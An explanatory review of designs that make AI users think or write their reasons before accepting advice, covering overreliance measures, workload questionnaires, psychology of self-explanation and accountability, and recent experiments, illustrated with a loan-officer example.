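# Asking AI users to explain their reasoning: gains in understanding and the cost of the effort

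## What it means to ask an AI user for reasons

Designers of some AI systems make users write something before they can read the system's answer or act on it. A student has to type an attempt at a problem before seeing the chatbot's solution, and a clerk who wants to overrule a recommendation has to explain why in a text box. In both cases, the user gives written reasons, explaining in ordinary language why they hold a view or make a choice. The designers hope that having to put their reasoning into words will make users think.

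Asking AI users for reasons is a response to overreliance, which means accepting AI advice that is wrong, sometimes despite knowing enough to reject it. The opposite error, rejecting advice that is right, is called underreliance. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) recount the case of lawyers who filed a court brief citing six precedents that a language model had made up. Such errors are easy to miss because an invented precedent comes in the same fluent, confident prose as a real one. Ibrahim and colleagues also used three language models to sort 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found that unchecked reliance accounted for a sustained share of them over the decade to 2025. Incident reports are a poor guide to frequency because unnoticed mistakes go unreported, and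 Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of harm from everyday chatbot use is still thin.

### From a fault of software to a design method

Designers call the added effort cognitive friction, a phrase that has nearly reversed its meaning since the programmer Alan Cooper introduced it. Cooper discussed it in *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum* (1999), a book about why software products are so hard to use. He meant the resistance a human mind meets "when it engages with a complex system of rules", as quoted in an article on StickyMinds, a website for software testers. He contrasted a violin with a microwave oven. A violin is hard to play, but it never enters a state in which the same bowing makes it sound like a tuba. A microwave oven's number keys do different things in different modes, and the cook cannot see or feel which mode the oven is in.

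For Cooper, friction came from hidden rules, not from difficulty alone. According to IEEE Micro's review of the book (2000), he blamed an industry in which programmers controlled the design and built interfaces that mirrored the program's inner workings. To remove the friction, he wanted specialists to design the interaction before anyone wrote code.

*Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions* (Cox, Gould and Cecchinato, 2016) argued for restoring a little of the friction that most designers had for years agreed should be removed. It proposed "microboundaries", small obstacles that delay an action just long enough for a person to consider it, much as freezing a credit card in a block of ice delays a purchase. A brief obstacle should prompt people to switch from fast, automatic thinking to slow, deliberate thinking, a common distinction in psychology. In one experiment the paper cites, people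 who copied numbers shown in a less legible font were more accurate and did not take measurably longer.

Gould, Chuang and colleagues (2021), in *A Special Interest Group on Designed and Engineered Friction in Interaction*, defined frictions as changes that make an interaction more taxing in some way. They admitted that the field had no clear definition and had not settled whether a friction has to work to count as one. They also raised a problem for all such designs, which is that people get used to obstacles. Computer users, for example, learn to click through security warnings out of habit, without reading them.

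The idea then moved to AI. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) proposed a model of where friction helps the users and developers of AI. In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) used "scaffolded cognitive friction" for systems that deliberately show the user conflicting machine arguments, and distinguished it from the friction of slow or cluttered screens. Their proposal is theoretical and was not tested on users. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) collected 73 friction designs from recent research and sorted most of them into three mechanisms. In this newer sense, cognitive friction is mental effort that an interface deliberately adds to an interaction, which excludes Cooper's microwave oven because its confusing design was unintentional.

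### One loan file, five designs

Suppose a loan officer at a small bank opens an application from a baker who wants $40,000 for a new oven. The bank's AI system recommends refusing the loan because the bakery's income fell by a third last year. The recommendation leaves out two facts that appear further down the file. A burst pipe closed the shop for four months, and sales have been above their old level since it reopened. The recommendation is bad, and the officer knows enough to see this if she reads that far and thinks about it.

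With one-click acceptance, she sees the recommendation above two buttons, Accept and Reject, and a single click on Accept refuses the loan. She may well have read the whole file first, but the design doesn't make that more likely, and at the end of a long afternoon a one-third drop in income looks like enough reason to refuse.

The bank could grey out both buttons for thirty seconds. This would make her wait without requiring any particular thought, so its effect would depend on whether she used the time to read down to the burst pipe or, say, to answer an email. Cox and colleagues report that a brief lockout gives people a chance to plan their next step, but that people switch to other work when the lockout is too long.

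The bank could instead hide the recommendation until she has written her own view of the application. She then has to examine the baker's case to find something to say, and she reaches a judgement before the AI's can influence hers. Chen and Gero built a chatbot that works this way, with users drafting a tentative answer before the model replies. Another of their designs requires prompts of at least 20 words. Early trials showed that people could easily get round a length rule alone, so Chen and Gero added a check that blocks prompts padded with the same sentence over and over. Such padding is a workaround, meaning input that meets a requirement without the thinking it is supposed to involve, and any requirement to write encourages some workarounds.

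Under required justification, the officer sees the recommendation at once but must write a reason before her decision to accept or reject it takes effect. Because the AI's reason is in front of her, the easiest thing to write is a copy of it: "Refused, income down by a third." A manager who read that later could not tell whether she had checked anything. If the bank requires reasons only when officers reject a recommendation, perhaps to save time, agreeing with the AI takes less effort than disagreeing.

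In the remaining design, the officer writes to the AI instead, telling it what she cares about. She might say that she discounts a single bad year with a known cause, or that the bank wants to keep shops open on the high street. The AI then works out its recommendation again. This can succeed even if the officer's view of the baker doesn't change, because the AI has gained information it lacked.

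Researchers also use a broader term, cognitive forcing, for any design that makes people think before they can take advice. This can be a writing task or just a wait, so an experiment that finds a benefit from cognitive forcing in general does not show that writing caused the benefit.

### What "improves understanding" can mean

A designer who says that one of these versions improves understanding could be making any of several claims, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

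The bank probably cares most about granting more good loans and refusing more bad ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found that 16 measured the accuracy of final decisions, making it the most common measure. But a user can be accurate without thinking. If the AI is right nine times in ten, an officer who accepts all its advice unread will be too. Discrimination is a stricter test, which measures how well her acceptances and rejections separate sound advice from flawed advice.

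She could discriminate well and still be unable to explain the case. Tested understanding is what she can explain to a colleague with the file closed, here why the baker's income fell and what would have made refusal the right answer. Perceived understanding is what she believes she understands, and a survey question about how clear she found the case measures only that.

The officer may also have to judge similar files alone, as in a week when the AI system is down. Months of writing reasons may have improved her unassisted performance, or months of relying on the AI may have weakened it, and her decisions during those months need not reveal which. Ibrahim and colleagues list the loss of skills among the long-term risks of overreliance, and Raees and Papangelis note that experiments on reliance rarely measure it. Finally, reasons that the officer addresses to the AI are meant to improve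 its understanding of her. If they work, its next recommendations should fit her priorities better and need less correction.

### Counting good and bad reliance

To measure any of this, the bank needs files with known outcomes, such as 100 old loans that borrowers have since repaid or defaulted on. New applications would not work, because once the bank refuses one, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Suppose the AI gives sound advice on 80 of the files and flawed advice on 20. The table shows invented results for one-click acceptance and for two ways a new design might change the officer's behaviour.

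| | One click | General wariness | Closer reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice accepted, of 80 | 72 | 56 | 64 |
| Flawed advice accepted, of 20 | 14 | 10 | 2 |
| All acceptances, of 100 | 86 | 66 | 66 |
| Overreliance | 14/20 = 70% | 10/20 = 50% | 2/20 = 10% |
| Underreliance | 8/80 = 10% | 24/80 = 30% | 16/80 = 20% |
| Discrimination | 90 − 70 = 20 points | 70 − 50 = 20 points | 80 − 10 = 70 points |
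| Correct decisions, of 100 | 78 | 66 | 82 |

Overreliance is the share of flawed recommendations that she accepts, and underreliance is the share of sound ones that she rejects. Her 14 wrong acceptances are 14% of all 100 files, but her overreliance is 70% because only 20 of the recommendations were flawed. The simplest measure of discrimination is the acceptance rate for sound advice minus the acceptance rate for flawed advice. Someone who accepted everything, or tossed a coin, would score around zero.

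Acceptances fall from 86 to 66 in both of the right-hand columns, but the wary officer has only become more reluctant to accept any advice. She separates good advice from bad no better than before and gets 12 more files wrong. A researcher who counted only acceptances would judge the two changes equally successful, and one who measured only overreliance would see an improvement in both. Psychologists often prefer an index called d′, which compares the two acceptance rates after converting them to a normal scale. Its values for the three columns are 0.76, 0.52 and 2.12, so by that measure she has got slightly worse.

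Being better at telling sound advice from unsound does not guarantee better decisions either. If the percentages in the table stay the same but the AI is right on 95 files out of 100, the one-click officer decides 87 correctly on average. The close reader decides only about 80 correctly, because she still rejects a fifth of all sound advice. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the two officers perform equally well when six in seven recommendations are sound.

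Acceptance also doesn't show what the officer had decided before she saw the advice. If she had already decided to refuse the baker, the AI did not influence her decision, even though she clicked Accept. Many recent experiments therefore record a first answer, show the advice, and record a final answer. Each of the three can be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis describe an approach that uses only the four in which the first answer and the advice differ in correctness. The officer's relative AI reliance is the share of files on which she switched to the right answer, among those where she began wrong and the AI was right. Her relative self-reliance is the share on which she kept her answer, among those where she began right and the AI was wrong.

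In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, people had to commit to an answer before they saw advice. This requirement is itself a form of cognitive friction. A comparison group that follows it can no longer accept advice with one click, so the experiment may understate what friction adds.

All these measures assume advice that a person can accept or reject as a whole. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that chatbots seldom give such advice. If the AI writes a two-page memo on the bakery, the officer may keep its figures, drop its conclusion and borrow its phrasing, a combination that fits none of the table's cells.

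### Measuring the effort

To measure how much friction burdens users, experimenters usually time participants and ask them about the workload they felt. The standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. NASA credits Sandra Hart of its Ames Research Center with developing it in the 1980s. Researchers first used it for tasks such as simulated flight.

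NASA's manual sets out a two-part procedure. The user marks each scale on a line of 20 intervals, which gives a rating from 0 to 100. For each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, she also picks the one that contributed more to the task's workload. The number of times she picks a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight. The overall score is the weighted sum of the ratings, divided by 15.

Suppose the loan officer has spent a morning writing required justifications. She rates mental demand 70, effort 65, temporal demand 60, frustration 55, performance 30 and physical demand 5, and her choices among the pairs give those scales weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. (Performance runs from good to poor, so a high rating means she thinks she did badly, which may well confuse people.) Her weighted ratings add up to 930, and dividing by 15, the sum of the weights, gives a score of 62. A plain average of the six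 ratings is 47.5, mainly because it counts physical demand, which is low for desk work, as much as the other scales.

Many researchers skip the paired comparisons that set the weights and report the plain average, called the "raw" TLX. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, gave the full version to seven people after a chart-reading task and got a score of 65 with the weights and 52 without them. That sample is tiny, but Hart reviewed 29 studies that compared the two versions and found the raw form more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. She remarked that researchers could use either. Workload scores are therefore much better for comparing conditions within an experiment than for comparing experiments. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX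 in HCI?*, review wider theoretical and methodological problems with measuring mental workload in human–computer interaction.

For friction, the separate scales are often more informative than the total, because the total could rise by the same amount for different reasons. If required justification raises the officer's mental demand but not her frustration, she may be doing the extra thinking the bank wanted. If it raises only her frustration, she is probably struggling with the text box.

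## What psychology says about explaining one's own reasons

Designers who ask a loan officer to type her reasons into a text box assume that explaining them will change how she thinks. Psychologists began testing versions of that assumption long before anyone applied it to AI, in experiments involving physics textbooks, jam and political opinions. Some of their results support asking for explanations, but others suggest that doing so could make her decisions worse.

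Explaining her reasons might help the officer in several ways. If she can't write down why the bakery's income fell, she has found a gap in what she knows. She may connect the file to things she already knew, for instance that a burst pipe rarely closes a shop twice. Writing also takes longer than forming an impression, so she looks again at a number that seemed alarming at first. But she may instead write down a reason that had nothing to do with her decision, or talk herself into the view she started with.

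### Students who explain to themselves

The best evidence in favour of explaining one's reasons comes from research on self-explanation, which means explaining material or one's own steps to oneself while working or learning. Much of this research goes back to a small study from the late 1980s. In *Self-Explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues had eight students work through the opening chapters of a university physics textbook. They then talked aloud while studying three worked examples on forces, and then solved 19 problems. The study took each student between 8 and 29 hours.

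The researchers compared what had been said by the four students who solved the most problems (82% on average) and the four who solved the fewest (46%). The successful students had made about 16 comments per example that explained some of the physics, against about 4 for the others. They had also made more remarks about not understanding something, with 9.3 per example against 1.1. One example treats the knot where three strings meet as "the body" without explaining that the equations apply there because the forces have to balance at the knot. Three of the four successful students said they didn't follow this step, while none of the less successful students did.

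The two groups started with similar knowledge of Newton's laws, so the successful students were not simply those who already knew them better. Before showing the examples, Chi and colleagues asked all the students to state the three laws and scored their answers against 12 component ideas. Both groups averaged 5.5. While explaining the examples to themselves, the successful students stated three more components on average, and the others almost none.

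Still, eight students is a very small sample, and the successful ones also spent nearly twice as long on each example. Explaining might be a by-product of learning, since people who understand something have more to say about it. To settle that, researchers have to tell some students to explain and give others no such instruction.

*Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) reports a meta-analysis of experiments that prompted learners to explain, covering 64 research reports, 69 effect sizes and 5,917 learners. The average effect on tests of learning was g = 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.65. Here g is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the spread of scores within the groups. If scores follow a normal curve, 0.55 puts the average student who was prompted to explain ahead of about 71% of those who were not. According to The Psychologist, the magazine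 of the British Psychological Society, the explanations were usually written, which makes the experiments similar to asking the officer to fill in a text box.

The average hides a lot of variation, and some of it matters for design.

| Experiments in Bisra's meta-analysis | Effect sizes | g |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69 | 0.55 |
| Compared with no additional explanation | 41 | 0.67 |
| Compared with a ready-made explanation | 6 | 0.35 |
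| Compared with another study technique | 7 | 0.30 |
| Learners explained what a concept means | 13 | 0.87 |
| Learners justified a choice or decision | 20 | 0.42 |
| Learners explained their planning or performance | 3 | 0.19 |
| Explainers took longer than the comparison group | 16 | 0.72 |
| Both groups took equally long | 5 | 0.41 |

The comparison with ready-made explanations matters for AI use because chatbots can supply explanations quickly. Learners who produced their own did better than learners who were given explanations, by about a third of a standard deviation. This suggests that the benefit doesn't come only from having more information, but the evidence is limited to six studies.

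The gains from explaining could come from spending more time on the material. Bisra describes an experiment in which 13- and 14-year-olds who explained each line of a text on blood circulation learned more than others who read every line twice, but they also spent about an hour longer on it. In another, primary-school pupils who explained their mathematics did little better than pupils who used the same time to solve extra problems. Across the five studies in which both groups took equally long, the effect was still 0.41. Most of the other studies did not report times for each group, so nobody can say precisely how much of the 0.55 comes from extra study time.

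The type of explanation may matter too. Asking people to justify a choice, as a bank normally would, had about half the effect of asking them what a concept means. The gap could be due to chance, because Bisra's tests confirmed a difference only between explaining concepts and explaining one's own planning or performance. If the gap is real, a bank would do better to ask "What does a one-year fall in income tell you about this business?" than "Why did you refuse?"

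The benefit seems to come from answering questions rather than from writing as such. In an experiment by Lin and Atkinson that Bisra describes, college students studied animations and diagrams of the heart and blood vessels. Some were given open questions, such as how the vessels work, with an empty box for the answer, while others were given the same box and could use it for notes. The students who answered questions did better on the test afterwards. In Bisra's own experiment, with 126 people recruited online, general prompts to explain led to better short answers than either prompts tailored to the text or no prompts, though people recalled no more of the passage.

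The gains at work may well be smaller than in these studies. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found small to moderate gains on tests taken straight after the exercise, but much weaker evidence that the gains last or appear in ordinary classrooms. The gains were also larger when students had help producing good explanations, which a bare text box doesn't provide.

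The officer's task also differs from a student's in a way that could reverse the effect. Students generally explain material that is correct, so working out why a step is right leads them towards the truth. If the officer works out why a bad recommendation might be right, the same effort leads her away from the truth. That favours the design in which she writes her own view before seeing the AI's. These experiments tested people's understanding, and sometimes how well they solved new problems, so they suggest that she will know the baker's case better and perhaps handle similar files better alone. They are much weaker evidence about whether she will catch the AI's mistakes. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, have since extended the idea to adults who talk to a general-purpose assistant.

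### Reasons people make up

In the 1970s, two psychologists at the University of Michigan challenged the assumption behind all this, arguing that when people write reasons, they are often not reporting on their own thinking.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, perhaps because they looked along the row and put off choosing until the end. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

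In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Such pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer (here Tide), from 10% to 20% on average. The students could recall the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

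Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons often infer what would plausibly cause such a decision, rather than remembering how they made it. They name the real cause if it is both noticeable and plausible, but otherwise they name a wrong one with equal confidence.

One older finding they discuss suggests that written reasons may not reveal overreliance. The social psychologists Latané and Darley showed in many experiments that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other bystanders are present. They asked their participants in every way they could think of whether the others had influenced them, and the participants kept saying no. An officer who has just read the AI's recommendation may be equally sincere when she writes that the fall in income decided the matter. Her manager would learn which reasons sound good for refusing a loan, but might learn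 nothing about how much the recommendation swayed her.

Researchers disagree about how far to generalise from this. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them, although their own predictions were no better than their participants' reports. The stocking study is also unusual because the stockings were identical, so no difference in quality could explain a choice. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied decisions closer to everyday ones, such as choosing between homes that differ in several respects. In five studies, people made a series of choices and then reported how they had made them. The researchers fitted computer models to the choices to infer the method each person had actually used, then compared it with the person's report. The reports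 were more accurate than the guesses of informed observers, and Morris and colleagues conclude that people often know how they made such choices.

A loan file is more like those homes than the stockings, because it explicitly lists the applicant's income, debts and collateral. The loan officer's account of how she weighed them may therefore be fairly good. Her account is a much weaker guide to influences outside the file, such as the order in which she read things or the recommendation at the top of the screen.

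### When giving reasons spoils the choice

An invented reason can do harm if people go on to act on it. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 college students tasted and rated strawberry jams. Before rating, half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the rest wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The ratings of students who analysed the jams correlated only 0.11 with an earlier ranking by trained tasters, which is close to no relationship, compared with 0.55 for the other students.

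In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every feature of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less closely than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler thought analysing reasons led to worse choices because it drew attention to whatever was easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam was, whether or not it mattered much. They thought rating every feature did so because it made the options look more alike.

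Experts may like different jam, so a better test is whether people regret their choice. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let students pick a poster to take home. Those who had first analysed their reasons chose different kinds of poster from the others and were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later. The researchers said that changing one's mind after reflection isn't bad in itself and could even leave people better informed.

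The jam study doesn't prove that thinking too much is bad, though it has become famous for doing so. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, points out that most participants tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have struggled to remember which was which. In an early version, five people gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but that sample is too small to support a conclusion.

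A related but bolder claim, that people choose better when distracted than when they think carefully, has failed to replicate. Dutch researchers had reported that 60% of people chose the best of four imaginary cars after being distracted by anagrams, against 25% of those who thought carefully, as if the unconscious mind had made the choice. A later experiment with almost 400 participants found no advantage for distraction under any of the conditions tested. Around 60% chose the best option whichever way they decided. This doesn't refute the jam study, which was about giving reasons rather than distraction, but it removes one argument for relying on intuition.

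The jam results are only a mild warning for the bank, because most of what matters about a loan can be put into words and a borrower either repays or doesn't. The risk is greater when people use AI to choose something they will have to live with and can't easily describe, such as a flat or the wording of a wedding speech. Making them write their preferences first could lead them to focus on the features that are easiest to name. The course study is also a reason not to turn the text box into a long checklist.

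### Explaining how, and arguing why

Asking someone how a thing works seems to have different effects from asking why they hold an opinion.

Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After writing out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for procedures, such as how to bake biscuits, and for the plots of films, probably because people have practised explaining these and know whether they can. People rarely have to explain a zip, and seeing its parts makes it feel familiar.

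The exercise lowers perceived understanding, bringing it closer to tested understanding, but it doesn't teach anyone how a lock works. Its practical value depends on what people do once they notice the gap.

In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked American participants for their positions on policies such as a flat tax or a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and then asked them to explain in detail how the policy would produce its effects. Afterwards, participants felt they understood the policies less, and their positions were more moderate. People who instead listed reasons for their position did not become more moderate in the same way. In a further experiment, those who had explained a policy were also less willing to give a small bonus payment to a group campaigning for their side.

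That result has not held up well. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) registered their plans, then repeated the key experiments with 306, 405 and 343 participants. As in the original experiments, explaining a policy made people feel that they understood it less. But it had no reliable effect on how extreme their positions were or how much they favoured their own side. Giving reasons for a position tended to strengthen it.

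The evidence looks solid that explaining how something works makes people less sure they understand it, but not that it changes their minds. If the officer has to explain how a fall in income would lead this particular baker to miss repayments, she may well find that she can't. That should make her less sure of the refusal and give her a reason to go back to the file, which mentions the burst pipe. But nothing in the policy experiments suggests that she will reverse the decision without rereading the file. If a box asks her to defend the refusal instead, she could end up more convinced of it than before.

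### Expecting to be asked

Written reasons at work usually have a reader. The officer is writing for a manager, or for an auditor who may open the file in two years' time, and that alone can change how she thinks. (Bisra's meta-analysis excluded studies in which people explained things to someone else, so it has no bearing on this.)

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed research on people who expect to justify their judgements to others. They found that accountability does not generally improve thinking. It helps most when people learn about it before forming an opinion and don't know what their audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, cares about accuracy, and is more interested in how they reached the decision than in how it turned out. People who don't know their audience's views can't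 simply say what it wants to hear, so they look for weak points in their own argument.

The effect of having to justify a judgment depends heavily on when people learn that they must. In a 1983 experiment by Tetlock, people read the evidence in a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. They normally gave too much weight to early evidence. This bias disappeared among people who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict, but remained among those who learned this after reading the evidence and before giving a verdict. The second group had apparently already interpreted the evidence in a biased way, and knowing that they would have to justify themselves could not undo this. People who have publicly committed themselves tend to spend their effort defending what they said.

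Accountability can also make good judgement worse. Lerner and Tetlock describe experiments in which accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they were trying hard to take everything into account. For example, an officer who must justify her decision might consider the baker's hobbies when making it.

This makes required justification harder to assess. On her first file, the officer may not know about the text box until she has clicked Reject, and she will probably defend the decision she has already made. From the second file on, she reads expecting to be asked for her reasons, which ought to help. But if the bank has spent a year telling staff how good its AI is, she also knows what her audience thinks, and the safest thing to write is that she agrees with the AI. Asking for reasons only when she disagrees would push her further towards agreeing.

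*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested the effect of accountability on people using an automated aid. Students carried out a simulated flight task with a computer that monitored the instruments for them and was usually, but not always, right. When it failed, they could miss a problem it had not flagged, or follow a wrong instruction even though the instruments contradicted it, which is plain overreliance. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people with an aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 97% for people working without one.

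Participants in the 2000 study who expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. So the effect of accountability depended on what they were accountable for. An officer who has to answer for how many files she clears in a day has no particular reason to check the AI, and may have a reason not to, because checking takes time.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tried a similar manipulation on 25 airline pilots. Telling the pilots that they would be held accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did check it more often and made fewer errors, but they may just have been more careful people. The result still suggests that a bank will get less from a new rule than the student experiment implies, because experienced staff already have a settled idea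 of what they answer for.

These participants expected a conversation afterwards but didn't have to fill in a box for every decision, so they had no extra work during the task. A bank could easily do the same by telling officers that a colleague will go through five of their files, chosen at random, with them each month. It wouldn't need to ask for any routine writing.

### What thinking feels like

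Every design that makes the officer think requires her to do something most people find unpleasant. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combines 170 studies in which 4,670 people in 29 countries carried out 358 different tasks and then filled in the NASA-TLX, the workload questionnaire described earlier. The more mental effort a task took, the more negative feeling people reported, and the association was strong. It held for students and military staff, and for people with and without a university education. Of the 15 factors that might have changed the association, only the study's location did so reliably. Effort was somewhat less unpleasant in studies from Asia than in those from Europe and North America.

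The data can't show that effort itself causes the bad feeling, because hard tasks also go wrong more often, and people who are annoyed may remember having worked harder. The finding is also compatible with people choosing to think hard, as the millions who play chess for fun do. David and colleagues suggest that people take on such effort for what they get from it, despite how it feels. People also differ consistently in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, and an average over thousands of participants hides these differences.

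For the bank, this means that a text box is unlikely to raise the officer's mental demand without also raising her frustration. Even a design that works will probably cause some frustration, so complaints from staff are weak evidence that it has failed. The discomfort also gives her a constant reason to look for a way to avoid the thinking that causes it. She is more likely to put up with it if she gets something in return, such as a decision she can defend when the baker calls to ask why.

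## Experiments in which users think or write before the AI answers

Researchers have recently tested several ways of delaying an AI's help until the user has had a chance to think. For example, a loan officer who has to wait for the AI's recommendation gets extra time with the file. She may also commit to a decision before she sees the recommendation, and she may have to put her thinking into words. Only the last of these needs a text box, so the bank would want to know which of them helps.

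### Advice about carbohydrates

Much of this research builds on an experiment with photographs of meals. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked people online to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from each meal and replace it with a similar-tasting one low in carbohydrates. Participants made both choices from lists of about ten. The researchers simulated an AI adviser so that they could control its mistakes. Its advice was right on three-quarters of the questions. On the other quarter, it overlooked the starchiest item on the plate and recommended replacing something that contained few carbohydrates. Anyone who compared the photograph with the AI's list of ingredients could in principle spot this mistake.

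Two designs showed the AI's suggestions immediately, with the carbohydrates each substitute would save and how similar it would taste. One of these also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other three designs were forms of cognitive forcing. In "on demand", users saw the suggestions only if they clicked a button. In "update", users answered alone, then saw the suggestions and could change their answers. In "wait", the researchers delayed the suggestions for 30 seconds behind a message that the AI was processing the image. They hoped that users would form a guess in the meantime and check the advice against it.

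Each participant answered 12 scored questions under each of two conditions, one of which might be working without AI. The analysis covers 199 people.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient removed | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole swap right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
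| Whole swap right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| AI's wrong swap copied in full | – | 30% | 26% |

Cognitive forcing cut overreliance from 64% to 48% when people chose which ingredient to remove. When the choice of replacement was counted too, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with forcing, people did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

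Forcing also failed to raise accuracy across all the questions. People did much better when the AI was wrong but hardly any better overall, so they must have done a little worse when it was right. A rough calculation from the averages in the table suggests that they removed the right ingredient on about 67% of those questions, compared with 72% when advice appeared at once. Discrimination would then have risen from about 8 points to 19. People got better at telling good advice from bad, but they also rejected more of the good advice, which was three times as common as the bad.

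Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence for this is mixed. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They did not find the task harder, though, and the small drops in trust and in wanting to use the system could be due to chance. The trade-off is clearer in the correlations, because people handled the AI's mistakes best under the conditions they trusted and liked least. Some of that may be because people trusted the AI less after noticing its mistakes, which is hardly a drawback.

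The researchers also split participants into halves by need for cognition, or how much they enjoy thinking. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct swaps from 2% to 11% in the half who enjoy thinking more. In the other half, the share rose from 3% to about 6%, which could be chance. The half who gained more also trusted and liked the forcing designs less, while the other half didn't mind them.

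Buçinca and colleagues concluded that such designs might widen the gap between the two kinds of people. The worry is reasonable, but the data only partly support it. The two halves improved almost equally at choosing which ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The researchers also analysed each half separately, and a clear gain in only one half doesn't establish that the gains differ.

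None of the three forcing designs required people to write down their reasons. The update design made people commit to an answer by choosing it from two menus, and the wait design only made them wait. The three did about equally well, but only about 44 people, on average, used each design, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between them. The similar results may therefore not mean that a pause is enough.

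### A chatbot that users unlock by writing

Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, asked 398 participants to write an essay of at least 200 words on the four-day working week, based on summaries of two sources in favour and two against. One group worked without AI, and another had a standard chatbot that would write text from the start.

A third group began with a chatbot that acted as a tutor. It discussed the essay but wrote none of it until the user's own draft contained a position and at least one supporting argument. A language model checked the draft and filled half of a progress ring for the position and half for the argument. Two good sentences could probably fill the ring. Of the 107 people in this group, 98 met the requirement and could then have the chatbot write text.

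The fourth group tested whether the delay alone would work as well. Its members started with the same tutor, but each got the writing mode, regardless of what they had written, at the same point that someone in the third group had unlocked it.

Everyone then judged eight short AI-written passages about the same sources, without help from AI but with the option to reread the summaries. Four passages were sound, and the other four either misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support. Participants who noticed a flaw had to say which kind it was.

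| | Standard chatbot | Unlocked by writing | Unlocked on a schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the essay, minutes | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Judging the passages, minutes | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Total, minutes | 45.5 | 45.4 | 47.9 |
| Messages sent to the chatbot | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of essay copied from the chatbot | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Flaws noticed | 49% | 49% | 53% |
| Kind of flaw right, if noticed | 78% | 90% | 84% |
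| Flaw noticed and kind right | 38% | 44% | 45% |

People who had to write first spent 4.8 minutes longer on their essays than people with the standard chatbot, but finished the passages 4.8 minutes sooner, so the total time was the same. They rated their effort at 5.2 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for the standard chatbot group, but did not report significantly more frustration or time pressure. This is a better result than one would expect from research on how unpleasant people find thinking.

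However, their judgement was no more accurate. All four groups, including the one without AI, judged between 62% and 66% of the passages correctly, and the differences could be due to chance. The writing group noticed no more flaws than the standard group. Among the flaws people noticed, the writing group was better at naming the kind of flaw, but the two groups may have noticed flaws of different difficulty. Across all the flawed passages, the writing group named the kind of flaw correctly in 44% and the standard group in 38%, which was not a significant difference.

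Su and colleagues suggest that people who wrote first had already worked out what the sources said, and so needed less time to check passages about them. This is plausible and would fit the research on self-explanation. It would also be useful to a bank whose staff check many AI memos about one application. For a single memo, the time saved in checking only offsets the time spent writing.

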